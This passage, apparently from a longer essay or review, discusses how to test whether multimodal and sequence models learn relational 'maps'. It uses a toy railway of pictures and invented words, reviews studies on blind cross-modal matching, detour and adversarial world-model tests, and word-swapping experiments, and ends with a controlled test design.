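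Decoders trained on a neural network's activity need two more controls. One is to shuffle the labels and retrain the decoder. If it still does well, it is memorising examples, and its success with the real labels is weak evidence about the network. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports this control for the vision-language model LLaVA-NeXT. With shuffled labels, the decoders scored only 10–16% on broad object categories and 5–6% on dog breeds.

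The random-label control can't show that the network learned anything, because a decoder might read the property from information already in the raw input. Testing for learning requires a comparison with an untrained network that has the same design and random weights. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes such a control for a test that links text embeddings from language models to picture embeddings from DINOv2. The researchers fitted one linear projection for each modality, using 9,600 matching examples. A good score on new examples would show that a simple translation between the two modalities exists, but not that the language model had made it, since the projections were fitted to the matching examples.

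On the railway, the tester could train a decoder to predict how many links a station is from the junction using its picture's embedding, and then apply the decoder to the words' embeddings. The decoder should do no better than chance on an untrained network, because neither a picture's appearance nor a word's spelling reveals the station's position. If it does better, the items contain a clue that the tester has missed. The test also needs a larger map, because with only seven stations and hundreds of coordinates, a linear decoder can fit almost any labels perfectly.

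## Matching pictures to words without any pairings

All the similarity measures start from the correct pairings. A researcher can also hide all the pairings and try to recover them from the two sets of distances. With no pairings to learn from, a lookup table has nothing to retrieve. Any accuracy reliably above guessing must then come from the relations within each modality, provided the items themselves contain no clues.

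### The railway with no words taught

Suppose a model has learned perfect maps from the walks but has never seen a picture with its word. This table gives the distance in links between any two pictures.

| | kettle | drum | ladder | shell | glove | clock | tree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kettle | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| drum | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 15 |
| ladder | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 13 |
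| shell | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 18 |
| glove | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| clock | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 14 |
| tree | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 19 |

The words have the same table, with the rows and columns in an unknown order. The task is to find the order that makes the two tables agree. Each candidate is a permutation π, which gives every picture i a different word π(i), and its cost is

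cost(π) = Σ [D(i, j) − D′(π(i), π(j))]²,

where D is the distance between two pictures, D′ is the distance between two words, and the sum runs over all 21 pairs of pictures. Of the 5,040 permutations, only the true one costs 0, because the railway has no symmetries. With perfect maps there is even a shortcut. The seven totals are all different, so the word whose distances add up to 14 must be the word for the clock.

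Real maps contain errors, so researchers look for the closest match instead of an exact one. Mathematicians call this a quadratic assignment problem. It is hard because how well *yorp* fits the clock depends on which words the other pictures get, so an algorithm can't match the pictures one at a time.

An obvious method starts with a random matching and keeps swapping two words whenever that lowers the cost. On the railway, this method can stop at a matching that is mostly wrong. Six of the stations lie on one line, from the shell through the kettle to the tree. Reversing this line in the correct matching exchanges the words for shell and tree, for ladder and clock, and for kettle and glove. All 15 distances along the line stay the same, and only the drum's six distances are wrong, by one link each. The cost is therefore only 6, although six of the seven words are wrong. Exchanging just the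 words for drum and ladder in the correct matching gives a higher cost, 8, although five words are still right. From the reversed line, every swap raises the cost to at least 12, so the method stops there, at a local optimum, which is a matching that no small change improves.

With seven stations, a computer can check every permutation, but that doesn't help if the maps are wrong. Suppose the model's word map places *plenk*, the word for the drum, 1.6 links from *tovi* and 1.4 from *kifa*, instead of 1 and 2, and its distances to the other four words are off by 0.6 in the same direction. The true matching then has a mismatch of 2.16 and the reversed one 0.96, so even a perfect search would return the reversed line.

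Zhao, Fiorucci and Ballan (2026), in *RankAlign*, prove a general limit on such errors. They state it for the rank order of similarities, but the same algebra works for distances. A wrong matching can beat the true one only if

change caused by the relabelling ≤ 2 × disagreement between the maps,

where each side is the square root of a sum of squared differences in distance. Reversing the line changes the distances by √6, or 2.45, so it can win only if the two maps disagree by at least 1.22. They reach that point when *plenk* is halfway between its right position and its wrong one. If the relabelling is a symmetry, the change is zero, and even perfect maps give no protection.

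### Ten classes, then a hundred

Schnaus and colleagues tried this on photographs in 2025. For each class, such as cats or aeroplanes, they averaged a vision encoder's embeddings of its photographs and, separately, a language model's embeddings of several phrases naming it. With ten classes, they could check all 3.6 million ways of matching the image averages to the text averages. DINOv2, which was trained only on images, did best. It reached 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 100% on CINIC-10, two image collections with the same ten classes. Most of the other vision models also beat chance, which is 10%.

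These are the best results from many combinations of models. They also depend on which photographs go into the averages. For one combination on CIFAR-10, accuracy averaged 69.5%, with a standard deviation of 24 points.

The method uses no image-word pairings, but it does need labels to determine which photographs to average together for each class. To avoid using labels, Schnaus and colleagues also had an algorithm group the photographs by similarity, then matched the ten groups to the ten words. With the best combination of models, the resulting classifier named 51.1% of the photographs correctly.

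They also compared search methods on a ten-class problem in which the lowest-cost matching was the correct one.

| Search method | Average cost | Classes matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Random permutations | 1.81 | 6.5% |
| Optimal transport | 1.31 | 33.5% |
| Fast approximate search (FAQ) | 0.55 | 38.0% |
| Computer-vision solver (MPOpt) | 0.33 | 94.0% |
| True optimum | 0.32 | 100% |

FAQ lowered the objective about 85% of the way from its value for a random matching to its minimum, yet got most of the classes wrong. As the reversed railway line suggests, this may be because the objective depends on distances between items, and a whole group of items can be in the wrong place with most of its distances intact. To fix that, an algorithm has to move many words at once.

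Accuracy fell as the number of classes grew. The results for up to about 40 classes look impressive, but Schnaus and colleagues used the true pairings to choose those classes, picking the subsets at each size whose picture and word distances agreed best. This shows that some large sets can be matched, but someone without the pairings could not have picked them out. CLIP also did best at most sizes, perhaps because the captions it trained on had shaped its picture distances.

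Matching all 100 classes of CIFAR-100 leaves no subset to choose. Zhao and colleagues found that the original method matched only 15% of them correctly, even with CLIP. They then replaced every similarity with its rank among all the similarities in the same modality, so that differences in spread between the two models' similarities no longer mattered. Accuracy rose to 79%, so much of the decline with size came from comparing raw values. Encoders trained without captions also improved. DINOv2's accuracy on classes of chest X-rays rose from 6% to 62%, though it varied widely between runs.

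Some of the shared structure is in the photographs before any network learns from them. When Schnaus and colleagues gradually shuffled the correct pairings, agreement between pictures and captions fell steadily. Agreement was lower with randomly initialised networks and with raw pixels, but it fell in the same way. Schnaus and colleagues suggest that related pictures often have similar colours, such as the green landscape behind many animals. Tests of blind matching therefore also need the untrained-network control.

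### Concepts and colours

Cognitive scientists had already proposed that people might learn words this way. Roads and Love (2019), in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, built one set of embeddings from how often words occur together in text and another from how often objects occur together in photographs. They generated matchings between words and objects, at every level of accuracy, and measured how well the two similarity tables agreed under each.

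The correlation between agreement and accuracy was 0.16 with 10 concepts, 0.67 with 30, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300. Each added concept gives the others one more relation that can distinguish them. The rise in correlation seems to conflict with the decline that Schnaus and colleagues found, but a larger set also has far more permutations to search, and often more concepts that closely resemble each other. Roads and Love measured how well the agreement score would guide a search for the matching, but did not run that search.

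They also found "misleading mappings", which are wrong but score higher than the correct one, like the reversed line when *plenk* is misplaced. Swapping two concepts from the same group, such as pear and apple, lowered the score by only 0.16% on average, compared with 1.31% for two from different groups, such as pear and violin. Adding a third set of embeddings, built from sounds, made the correct mapping stand out more, especially when there were few concepts.

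One limitation is that the main photograph embeddings came from lists of objects that people or machines had already labelled in each picture. Roads and Love report that embeddings computed from pixels also aligned relatively well with text.

A study of colour shows how little a high similarity score can reveal about matching. In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) used a set of 93 colours and judgements from 426 people with typical colour vision about how similar pairs of them looked. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the same judgements, with each colour given as a text code, and added two standard formulas for colour difference, LAB and RGB. They then hid the labels and matched the colours with a relaxed version of the cost above. They ran the search 500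 times and kept the result with the lowest cost, a rule that needs no labels. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* uses the same rule.

| Compared with people's judgements | Correlation of similarities | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB formula | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB formula | 0.60 | 5.4% |

Chance is 1.1%. The LAB formula correlated with people's judgements almost as well as GPT-4 did, but matched hardly any colours. A correlation of 0.71 can come from broad agreement about which colours are far apart, and many wrong matchings preserve that. (GPT-4's success is not a case of two structures learned independently, since GPT-4 learned from text that people wrote.)

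### From classes to single pictures

Averaging over a class removes much of the variation between photographs. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) took on the harder task of aligning individual pictures and captions. Their method, GeoWarP, sorts each modality into 30 clusters and matches the clusters by their distances, which gives a rough first pairing. It then finds the rotation that best aligns the picture embeddings with those of their assigned captions, reassigns the captions, and repeats both steps 100 times.

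The error measure is the share of captions that are closer to a picture than its own caption, averaged over all pictures. A perfect alignment scores 0 and guessing scores 0.5. GeoWarP averaged 0.154 over 21 combinations of vision and language models, compared with 0.0006 for CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs. When the pictures and captions came from different datasets, the error was 0.236, so the method did not depend on hidden pairs within one dataset. GeoWarP mostly gets the type of scene and the broad kind of object right, but often misses details.

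That is still enough for some classification. GeoWarP scored 69.1% on CIFAR-10, although it had been aligned on a different set of images. The 2025 classifier had scored 37.3% with the same combination of models.

In *From Pairwise to Collective*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) split the dataset in half and took only images from one half and only captions from the other, so no image had its own caption among the texts. They ran GeoWarP five times on each of 21 combinations and counted a run as failed if its error exceeded 0.05. Of the 105 runs, 68 failed, which an average could hide.

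To address this, they pooled the encoders. They knew which embeddings belonged to the same image because every vision encoder had processed the same images. They joined each image's embeddings into one long list and compressed it to 768 numbers. They did the same for the captions, then searched for a single rotation between the two pooled spaces. They could connect each encoder to its pool directly, without another search.

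| | GeoWarP, separate runs | Pooled encoders | Rotation fitted to true pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 68 of 105 | 0 of 105 | 0 of 105 |
| Average error | 0.1457 | 0.0099 | 0.0036 |
| Zero-shot accuracy, ten datasets | 10.9% | 19.6% | 24.7% |
| Correct caption ranked first | 6.2% | 22.0% | 36.0% |

The encoders in these runs had learned from images alone or text alone. Pooling brought zero-shot accuracy most of the way to what the same kind of map reaches when fitted on 41,391 true pairs. But an error of 0.0099 still means that, in a collection of 40,000 captions, about 400 rank ahead of the right one. Pooling was also less dependable on two smaller collections, where newly fitted pooled alignments had errors above 0.3, although the rotation found on the first dataset worked there too.

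### A good fit with the wrong matches

GeoWarP optimises a fit score, the average similarity between each rotated picture and its assigned caption. Computing this score requires no true pairs, but the score can be high even when the assignments are wrong, because it measures only how closely the two clouds of points overlap.

Yin and colleagues used the pooled solution to find out why separate runs had failed. In 44 of the 48 failed runs that were still better than guessing, the pooled solution had a higher fit score. The search had missed a better answer, as when swapping words stops at the reversed line. The pooled solution scored higher in only two of the 17 runs that were close to guessing. In the other 15, the wrong alignment had the higher fit score, as with the misplaced *plenk*, so a longer search would not necessarily have helped.

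The same thing happened with radiology images and with molecules. Separate and pooled runs both had errors of about 0.5, close to guessing, while maps fitted to true pairs had errors of 0.15 and 0.056. The wrong maps still got better fit scores.

Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues found that the similarity of the two geometries strongly predicts success, but measuring that similarity requires pairs. As a partial substitute, Yin and colleagues check whether an alignment assigns the same captions as alignments of other encoders do. Among 161 alignments, 124 of which had failed, a randomly chosen successful alignment scored higher on this agreement than a randomly chosen failed one 97% of the time, compared with 87% for the fit score. But no single cut-off worked on every dataset. One chosen on the first dataset rejected 13 of 20 successful alignments on another.

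### Who does the matching

Together, these studies show that separately learned structure can contain enough information to recover many pairings. In every case, an outside algorithm recovered them, using only distances from the encoders. It had all the pictures and words at once, compared huge numbers of assignments, and kept the best. A multimodal model that is shown the clock and has to produce a word may contain the same two sets of distances but never match them to each other.

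There is some evidence that people align such structures themselves. In the experiment with monsters and houses, Aho and colleagues fitted several models of learning to each participant's answers. A model that tries to align the two layouts as wholes fitted best for 84.2% of participants whose layouts corresponded and 54.3% of those whose houses were randomly assigned. Aho and colleagues interpret the second figure as people attempting alignment even when it doesn't help, but it could also mean that the model is flexible enough to fit other strategies. The participants learned from six taught pairings, so they were not matching without any pairings.

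A few known pairings make the task much easier. *Signatures of cross-modal alignment in children’s early concepts* describes simulated learners that knew a handful of words and had to match two new words to two new objects. Using only relations to the known words, they were right more than 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did better when the known words were ones that children learn early.

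Blind matching is most useful to a tester as an estimate of how much accuracy structure alone could provide. Counting symmetries gives the limit for a perfect map, whereas matching uses the maps the model has learned. On the railway, the tester would take the model's embeddings of the seven pictures and seven words before teaching any pairings, then calculate one table of distances between the pictures and another between the words. For a fair comparison, the algorithm should then receive the same pairings as the model. With kettle and tree fixed, only 120 permutations remain, so the tester can check them all.

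If the algorithm gets all five withheld words right and the model gets one, the model has learned the structure but doesn't use it to answer. If both do badly, the maps may be too inaccurate to match. If the model does better than the algorithm, it may have used information from outside the map, such as a leaked pairing. But the algorithm's score can also underestimate what the maps make possible, because the tester may have taken the embeddings from the wrong layer, or the model may store links in a form that simple distances don't capture.

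## Changing a link, a label or a route

If the tester corrects a link on the railway, a matching algorithm can rerun on the new distances and produce new pairings, but a stored list of pairings stays the same because nothing connects it to the links. The tester can therefore change one relation after the model has learned the railway and see which answers change. If the model has learned a map, every answer that depends on that relation should change, and no others.

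Suppose the picture walks had put the shell on the wrong branch. The model now gets corrected walks, in which the shell is next to the drum instead of the ladder, while the word walks stay the same. Only two of the 21 distances between pictures change. The distance from shell to drum falls from three links to one, and the distance from shell to ladder rises from one to three. But the drum's position among the pictures now matches that of *dasso* among the words, and the ladder is alone on its branch, like *plenk*. The drum and the ladder should therefore swap words, while the shell, glove and clock keep theirs.

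A model that had already worked out and stored all five withheld words would still get three right, or 60%. The tester should therefore report two scores, one for the answers that should change (here 0 out of 2) and one for those that should stay the same (3 out of 3). Both kinds of error occur when researchers edit facts in a model's weights. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *BaseRSI* that such edits miss related knowledge and can damage general abilities. Gemma did something similar when it learned new names from descriptions but kept most of the old ones for photographs.

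### Things that move

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Space*, moved or turned objects in matching text and image worlds. A model first explored several rooms, through either short descriptions ("chair is front-left and near") or rendered views, and wrote out its map as it went. After the changes, it looked again. Models often kept the old positions even after observing the new ones, more so with images than with text. The layouts were the same in both worlds, so the extra difficulty came from the images. However, a map written on request may differ from whatever the model uses to answer other questions.

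GPT-5.2 scored 57% on the spatial tasks when it was given a record of an exploration in the image world, and 46% when it had to explore for itself. The railway test supplies the walks, which removes errors caused by poor exploration.

Models can also lose track of a single moving object. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) tested them on videos of a ball hidden under one of several cups. Most models were nearly perfect when the cups stayed still, a task that requires only the opening frames. Accuracy dropped sharply after one swap and soon fell to chance. Two Gemini 3 models failed even when the cups stayed still, because they described long sequences of swaps that never happened. They were nearly perfect when asked where the ball was at the start of the video. A test of change therefore needs a condition with no change, or the tester may mistake invented changes for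 a failure to update.

### A blocked route

The railway has no loops, so closing a line cuts the railway in two. Suppose the tester adds a line between the shell and the glove. The usual route from the kettle to the clock goes through the glove and takes two links. If the line between the kettle and the glove closes, the detour goes through the ladder, the shell and the glove, and takes four links. A model that has only stored the usual route can't find the detour.

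The networks that Vafa and colleagues trained on taxi routes failed this kind of test badly, though how badly depended on the routes. Vafa and colleagues also devised two measures to find out why. Both use the taxi's state, which is its current intersection and destination. A network should allow the same continuations after histories that reach the same state, and it should distinguish histories that reach different states.

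The continuations have to be long enough to tell stations apart. On the original railway, a train at either the ladder or the glove can travel one stop further from the junction, but only the train at the glove can travel two. A test of only one step would treat the two stations as the same.

For the first measure, called compression, Vafa and colleagues took two routes to the same state and sampled 30 complete continuations from the network after one route. The state passed only if the network also gave every turn in them a probability above 1% after the other route. For the second measure, distinction, they listed the shortest continuations that are legal from one state but not from another. Recall is the share of these that the network accepts from the first state and rejects from the second.

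| Routes used in training | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid trips, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 20% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with varied street lengths | 5% | 24% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 50% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

(The detour rate is the chance, at each turn, that a random legal turn replaces the network's choice.)

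The network trained on random walks had a compression score of 100% when the test covered only the next turn, but 50% when it covered complete continuations. Evidently a network can cope with many detours without a fully coherent map. This network had more trouble when the detour was always the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability, completing 51% of its trips at a detour rate of 75%.

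Occasional errors can't explain the impossible streets in the map reconstructed from the network's routes. Vafa and colleagues added random errors to correct routes at the network's own error rate, and the map they reconstructed from these was much closer to Manhattan.

Two networks trained on the board game Othello differed even more, although they had looked alike on older tests. The one trained on championship games scored 0% on compression and 27% on distinction recall, while the one trained on synthetic games scored 98% and 100%. When random legal moves replaced a tenth of each network's own moves, the championship network completed 5% of its games without an illegal move and the synthetic network completed 97%. Experts rarely play bad moves, so a network trained on their games sees few examples that would help it tell a bad move from an illegal one.

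Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues settled all the seats, but scored only 21% on compression, because it would accept a further statement after one set of clues and reject it after another set that left the same arrangements possible. This measure is harsh, since the researchers tried five further statements for each state and a single inconsistency meant the model failed that state. A model that misjudged 16% of statements at random would also score 21%.

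### Looking for the weak spots

Random detours may miss the places where a map is wrong. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) searched for those places in 24 networks trained on chess games. Their strongest adversary played White and won if the network played an illegal move. It made only legal moves itself, always choosing the one after which the network gave the highest probability to some illegal reply.

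On ordinary test games, 99.75% to 99.98% of the moves predicted by the networks with the most training data were legal. Yet the adversary made one of them, trained on 10 million random games, fail in 97% of games. The same network failed in 17% of games when White played the moves the network rated most likely, in 67% when White moved at random, and in 52% when White used the least-likely-move detours of Vafa and colleagues. These failure rates are naturally higher than per-move rates, because each game gives the network dozens of chances to fail. Still, none of the 24 networks was sound, which would require never making an illegal move after a legal sequence.

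Openings from the training set made some networks look better than they were. The adversary won just under 40% of the time against a network trained on 16 million human games when play began from those openings, and 86% of the time when it began after 60 random legal moves. Some networks also became unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the maximum length in their training data, although the rules do not change at that point.

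The networks often contained the information they needed to avoid illegal moves. Balogh and Jelasity used a linear readout to recover the board from the networks' activity, and in another attack they chose moves to make that readout wrong. For the networks trained on the most data, 81–98% of the illegal moves this attack produced were also illegal on the recovered board. In those cases the readout had the relevant part of the position right, but the network did not use this information when it chose a move.

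### Seen in passing

A detour changes the route to a familiar goal, whereas the latent-learning experiments with rats changed the goal to something the animals had only passed on the way. *Latent learning*, by Lampinen and colleagues, adapts these experiments for artificial agents. Each maze contained 20 objects, and the agent could see only a square of 5 × 5 cells around itself. In training it had to find 15 of the objects, and it passed the other five many times but never had to go to them. These five differed from maze to maze, so an object that was never a goal in one maze could be a goal in another.

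One kind of agent learned from images and rewards in 3,072 mazes. Another learned from text characters by imitating the best routes in 100 mazes. Both were far better at reaching familiar goals from new starting points than at reaching the five objects. They sometimes reached the objects, but an agent can do that by wandering. Inattention is unlikely to explain the poorer performance on the objects, at least for the first kind of agent, because its training also required it to reconstruct the images it saw.

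Lampinen and colleagues then gave the agents records of relevant past episodes. Both the text and the image agents reached the new goals significantly more often, though still much less often than the familiar ones. For the text agents, the researchers chose routes that began near the agent's position and had the object in view at some point, so copying an old route until the object appeared might have been enough. The image agents' improvement is more interesting because they got irrelevant episodes mixed in with the useful ones. But the image agents failed if each training episode had contained only one goal, and did badly if they had trained in only 100 mazes.

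On the railway, the tester could train a model to give routes to every picture except the clock, and then ask for the route to *yorp*. The model would have to work out which station the word refers to and how to get there. The tester should also ask for the route to the clock's picture. If the model can reach the picture but not the word, it has learned the route but failed to make the cross-modal inference.

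### Changing all the words

Exchanging words changes the pairings. A consistent exchange leaves the relations intact, but a random one destroys them, much as the shuffled-map control does. A model that relies on relations should do well after a consistent exchange and badly after a random one, whereas a model that relies on lookup should do badly after both.

Patel and Pavlick (2022) tried this with text-only models, the largest being GPT-3, in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*. They put examples in the prompt, such as numerical colour codes with the names of the colours, and tested the model on names they had held back. For example, the prompt might contain mostly reds and the test might require the name of a blue. For the consistent change, they rotated the whole colour space, so that each name got a new code but kept its relations to the other names. They rotated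 compass directions in the same way and swapped pairs such as left and right. This table gives the share of cases in which one of GPT-3's three most probable answers was correct.

| Held-back words | Usual meanings | Consistent change | Random change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 64% | 65% | 21% |
| Compass directions | 60% | 61% | 9% |
| Colours | 34% | 36% | 13% |

*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a look-up table could hardly explain the colour result, since the rotated pairs were probably not in the training data. The absolute scores are less impressive than they look, because picking three of the six spatial words at random would include the right one half of the time, and Patel and Pavlick accepted "red" for "deep tuscan red". But these allowances were the same for both changes, so the difference between the last two columns is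 good evidence that GPT-3 used relations. In a related test, *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) swapped, rotated and shuffled axes to see whether language models could locate objects with an altered compass.

A vision-language model receives a code for the position of each patch of a picture. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) changed these codes without changing the picture. Random shuffles of the columns, which reverse the order of two objects half of the time, flipped half as many left-right answers in Qwen2.5-VL-7B as a mirror image did. That would fit a model that reads left and right from the order of the codes. But random shuffles that kept the objects in order also flipped 17–44% of the answers in the four models tested, so disturbing the codes has a large effect by itself.

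Other multimodal tests put new labels in the prompt. Rostami (2026), in *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*, found that some models kept relying on what they knew from training instead of adopting the new labels. Even with ordinary labels, adding examples could lower accuracy. Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy at sorting photographs into four classes fell from 94% with no examples to 38% with 64 correct ones. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports both gains and losses. Sixteen examples raised Gemma 4 31B's score from 42% to 76% on complex counting tasks, but lowered Qwen3.5-4B's from 95% to 23% on simple ones.

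These tests are easier than Patel and Pavlick's in one respect. If the prompt contains an example of every label, the model can copy the label of the most similar picture without using any relations. Failure doesn't show that the model lacks a map either, since it may just be unable to stop using the old names. The railway avoids this problem at first because its words are invented. If the tester swaps them later, *yorp* becomes an old name too, so it is safer to give the new labels to a fresh copy of the model.

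### A chicken with three legs

In an altered picture of a familiar thing, the correct answer can differ from the fact a model has stored. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, added a third leg to birds, a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo and an extra row to chessboards, then asked models to count. Five leading models of the time made no mistakes on the original pictures. On the altered ones they averaged 17% accuracy, and only 1% on birds with an extra leg. About 76% of their answers were the number that is normally correct, which leaves roughly 7% for all other mistakes. The models were therefore usually giving the normal number for the thing they had recognised, rather than miscounting.

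Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points, and writing the subject's name in the picture lowered it by 2 to 6 points. Both results are consistent with lookup, because the background and the name help the model recognise the subject but don't help it count.

Newer models do better, but the problem remains. Zhang, Dong and colleagues found that GPT-6 Luna scored 51% on 128 questions from this test, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 63% and Qwen3.8-27B scored 75%. They then edited Qwen's weights so that it processed pictures in finer detail and followed a counting procedure, which raised its score to 91%. Finer detail alone raised it to only 78%. Most of the improvement therefore came from making the model count, which it could already do.

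Failure on these pictures is clear evidence of lookup, but success is much weaker evidence of a map, because a model can count three legs without representing how chickens relate to other things.

### One station, two modalities

Vafa and colleagues compared histories within a single modality. Their measures could be extended to two modalities, although this is not an established test. A station's picture and its word refer to the same place, so they should allow the same next steps. Different stations that look alike should still allow different next steps.

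To test the first requirement, the tester shows the model either the clock or *yorp* and asks which walks, given in words, can follow. Three walks of two steps are legal from that station: *kifa* then *tovi*, *kifa* then *yorp*, and *wendit* then *yorp*. The score is

agreement = walks accepted after both cues / walks accepted after at least one.

A model with a map scores 3/3. A lookup system that mistakes the clock for the kettle will continue as if from *tovi*, where five such walks begin. Two of those five are also legal from *yorp*, so the two sets share two of six distinct walks, an agreement of 33%. Nearby stations share continuations, so the tester has to compute this baseline for each station. Under the all-or-nothing rule that Vafa and colleagues used for compression, the lookup system would fail. The test also has to use a withheld pairing. If it used the kettle, a system could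 convert the picture to *tovi* and agree with itself perfectly.

For the second requirement, suppose the tester uses the drawing of the ladder at the glove's station too. A walk that shows the clock and then the ladder has reached the station called *kifa*, where the next word can be *tovi* or *yorp*. A walk that shows the shell and then the ladder has reached *dasso*, where the next word can be *tovi* or *murel*. If the tester asks for the next word, a model can pass by naming the station the train has just left, *yorp* or *murel*, because a train can always go back. It is better to ask for the word for the last picture and count the pair as correct only if the model answers *kifa* the first time and *dasso* the second. A system that uses only the last picture will give the same word both times and never get a pair right.

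The two scores need to be read together, because a model that accepts every walk after every cue has perfect agreement but can't tell any two stations apart. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a model may have the same wrong neighbours for the clock and for *yorp*.

### How good does a map have to be?

It would be odd to deny that a model has a map because of faults that human maps also have. Balogh and Jelasity treat a single illegal move as showing that a network's model of chess is unsound, and few people would pass an equivalent test on their own city. Gatti et al. (2022), in *Spatial representations without spatial computations*, cite evidence that people finding their way rely heavily on associations rather than on distances and angles. They also note that models built only from data on which words occur together can recover some properties of geographical maps. Chrastil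 and Warren's participants seem to have used a network of local distances to take new routes.

The test with the corrected link has the same limitation. It can expose stored answers, but it is poor at separating a local map from a complete one. A model with a local map stores only the immediate neighbours of each picture and word. It would change the ladder's word to *plenk* because the ladder is now alone on its branch, but it couldn't tell the drum from the glove and would have to guess which is *dasso* and which is *kifa*. On average it would get 1.5 of the two affected words right and 2.5 of the other three. This is close to the 2 and 3 of a complete map and far from the 0 and 3 of a model that stored its answers.

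A larger railway would make the difference visible. The tester could change one link and plot the share of affected answers that the model corrects at each distance from the change. A model with stored answers would correct none of them, a model with a complete map would correct them all, and a model with a local map would do well nearby and worse further away. People could learn the same railway and take the same test, which would show how much decline is normal with a working map.

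## A complete test, with its controls and its arithmetic

Each test so far excludes some ways to score well without a map, but none excludes them all. The following design combines parts of published experiments, but none of them included the whole design, so its scores are worked examples, not results.

### Forty railways

The tester makes 40 railways with the same shape as the earlier one, a junction with branches of one, two and three stations. This takes 280 pictures and 280 words, all of them invented. If a picture showed a real kettle, the model would have to suppress the English name to answer *tovi*. The words should also all have the same number of tokens. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026), which tests whether a new word still fits an object after its appearance changes, used only invented words of exactly three tokens. The tester assigns pictures and words to stations at random.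 The kettle, the drum and the other items from the earlier railway can stand for the items on any of the 40.

Wen and colleagues used 100 photographs per person. With the same number of drawings per object, the tester needs 28,000 for training, plus at least one more per object for the test. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned their model on a single graphics processor, so training should not be expensive.

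The test drawings should show each object from a familiar side. Frey (2026), in *4MT-VLM*, gave 16 models a clinical test of the hippocampus in which the subject must recognise a landscape from a new viewpoint. When the camera moved by 135°, the models scored below the 25% expected from guessing, while people scored 85%. Gemini 3.8 Flash was right on 39% of the rotated trials. That task also tests maps, but in the railway test, viewpoint errors would only hide what the model had inferred.

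Training mixes word walks, picture walks and single items. In a word walk, the model reads a series of neighbouring words and predicts each next one. Walks of eight are long enough to cross the whole railway, and *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?* (2026) uses the same length. A vision-language model can't answer with a picture, so in a picture walk the tester shows it a series of pictures followed by two numbered ones from the same railway, and the model answers with the number of the one that comes next. The single-item examples ensure that every picture and every word appears the same number of times.

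The third kind of example is the pairing. For each railway, the tester teaches the pairings for kettle, glove, clock and tree, which are at the junction and along the longest branch. The tester withholds the pairings for drum, ladder and shell. All three can be worked out from a map, because the drum is next to the junction and at the end of a line, the ladder is next to the junction with one station beyond it, and the shell is that station.

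In each test question, the model sees a new drawing of one of these three objects and the railway's seven words in random order, and has to choose a word immediately. It gets no feedback, and each question starts a new conversation. There are three questions for each of the 40 railways, or 120 in total.

### Links the model must know first

Before scoring the withheld pairings, the tester checks what the model learned directly. The model should recognise new drawings, recall the four taught words, and identify which pictures are neighbours and which words are neighbours.

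An experiment that Xu and colleagues had to abandon shows why. They wanted to test whether a vision-language model could answer questions about one spatial relation, such as "above", after training only on its opposite. The models failed to learn even the relation they were trained on, so failure on its opposite would have been uninformative. In their main experiment, on category words such as "bird", they first confirmed that the language models knew the categories from text alone. The two models scored 78.5 and 88.5 on a measure that penalises both missed and false detections, compared with 46.7 for always giving the more common answer.

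Even a strict-sounding pass mark may be too low. Each railway has six links between pictures and six between words. If the model has a 95% chance of getting each link right, and its errors are independent, it gets all 12 right on only 54% of the railways. At 99% per link, the figure is 89%. Not every answer depends on every link, but the tester should report the withheld score both for all 120 questions and for only the railways where the model passed every check.

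### The shuffled-map control

A model could pass all these checks and still get some withheld words right without a map, by elimination or from a clue in the items that the tester overlooked. The shuffled-map control measures how many words a model gets right in these ways. A fresh copy of the original model trains on the same drawings, words and four pairings, and each item appears as often as before. Only the relations between items change. If the copy trained on the real railways does better, the difference must come from the relations.

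There are two ways to scramble them. In the first, the tester pools all the words from one railway's walks, shuffles them and cuts them into new walks, then does the same with the pictures. Shuffling each walk separately would not be enough, because a short walk visits only part of the railway and its items would stay close together. After the full shuffle, *dasso* still appears with the same six other words, so the model can learn that they belong together. It can also still learn the pairings and answer by elimination. But no word is consistently next to any other, so there are no positions to learn.

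Random series are also harder to predict than real walks, and a model that trains on them may learn less in general. The second method avoids this by leaving the picture walks as they are and moving the words to random stations before the word walks begin. *Dasso* might move to the end of the longest branch. Both maps are still as regular as the real ones, but a picture's position no longer indicates its word. But a model that relies on its maps will give wrong answers and may do worse than guessing, which would exaggerate the benefit of the real map. The tester can run both versions and use the higher score as the control.

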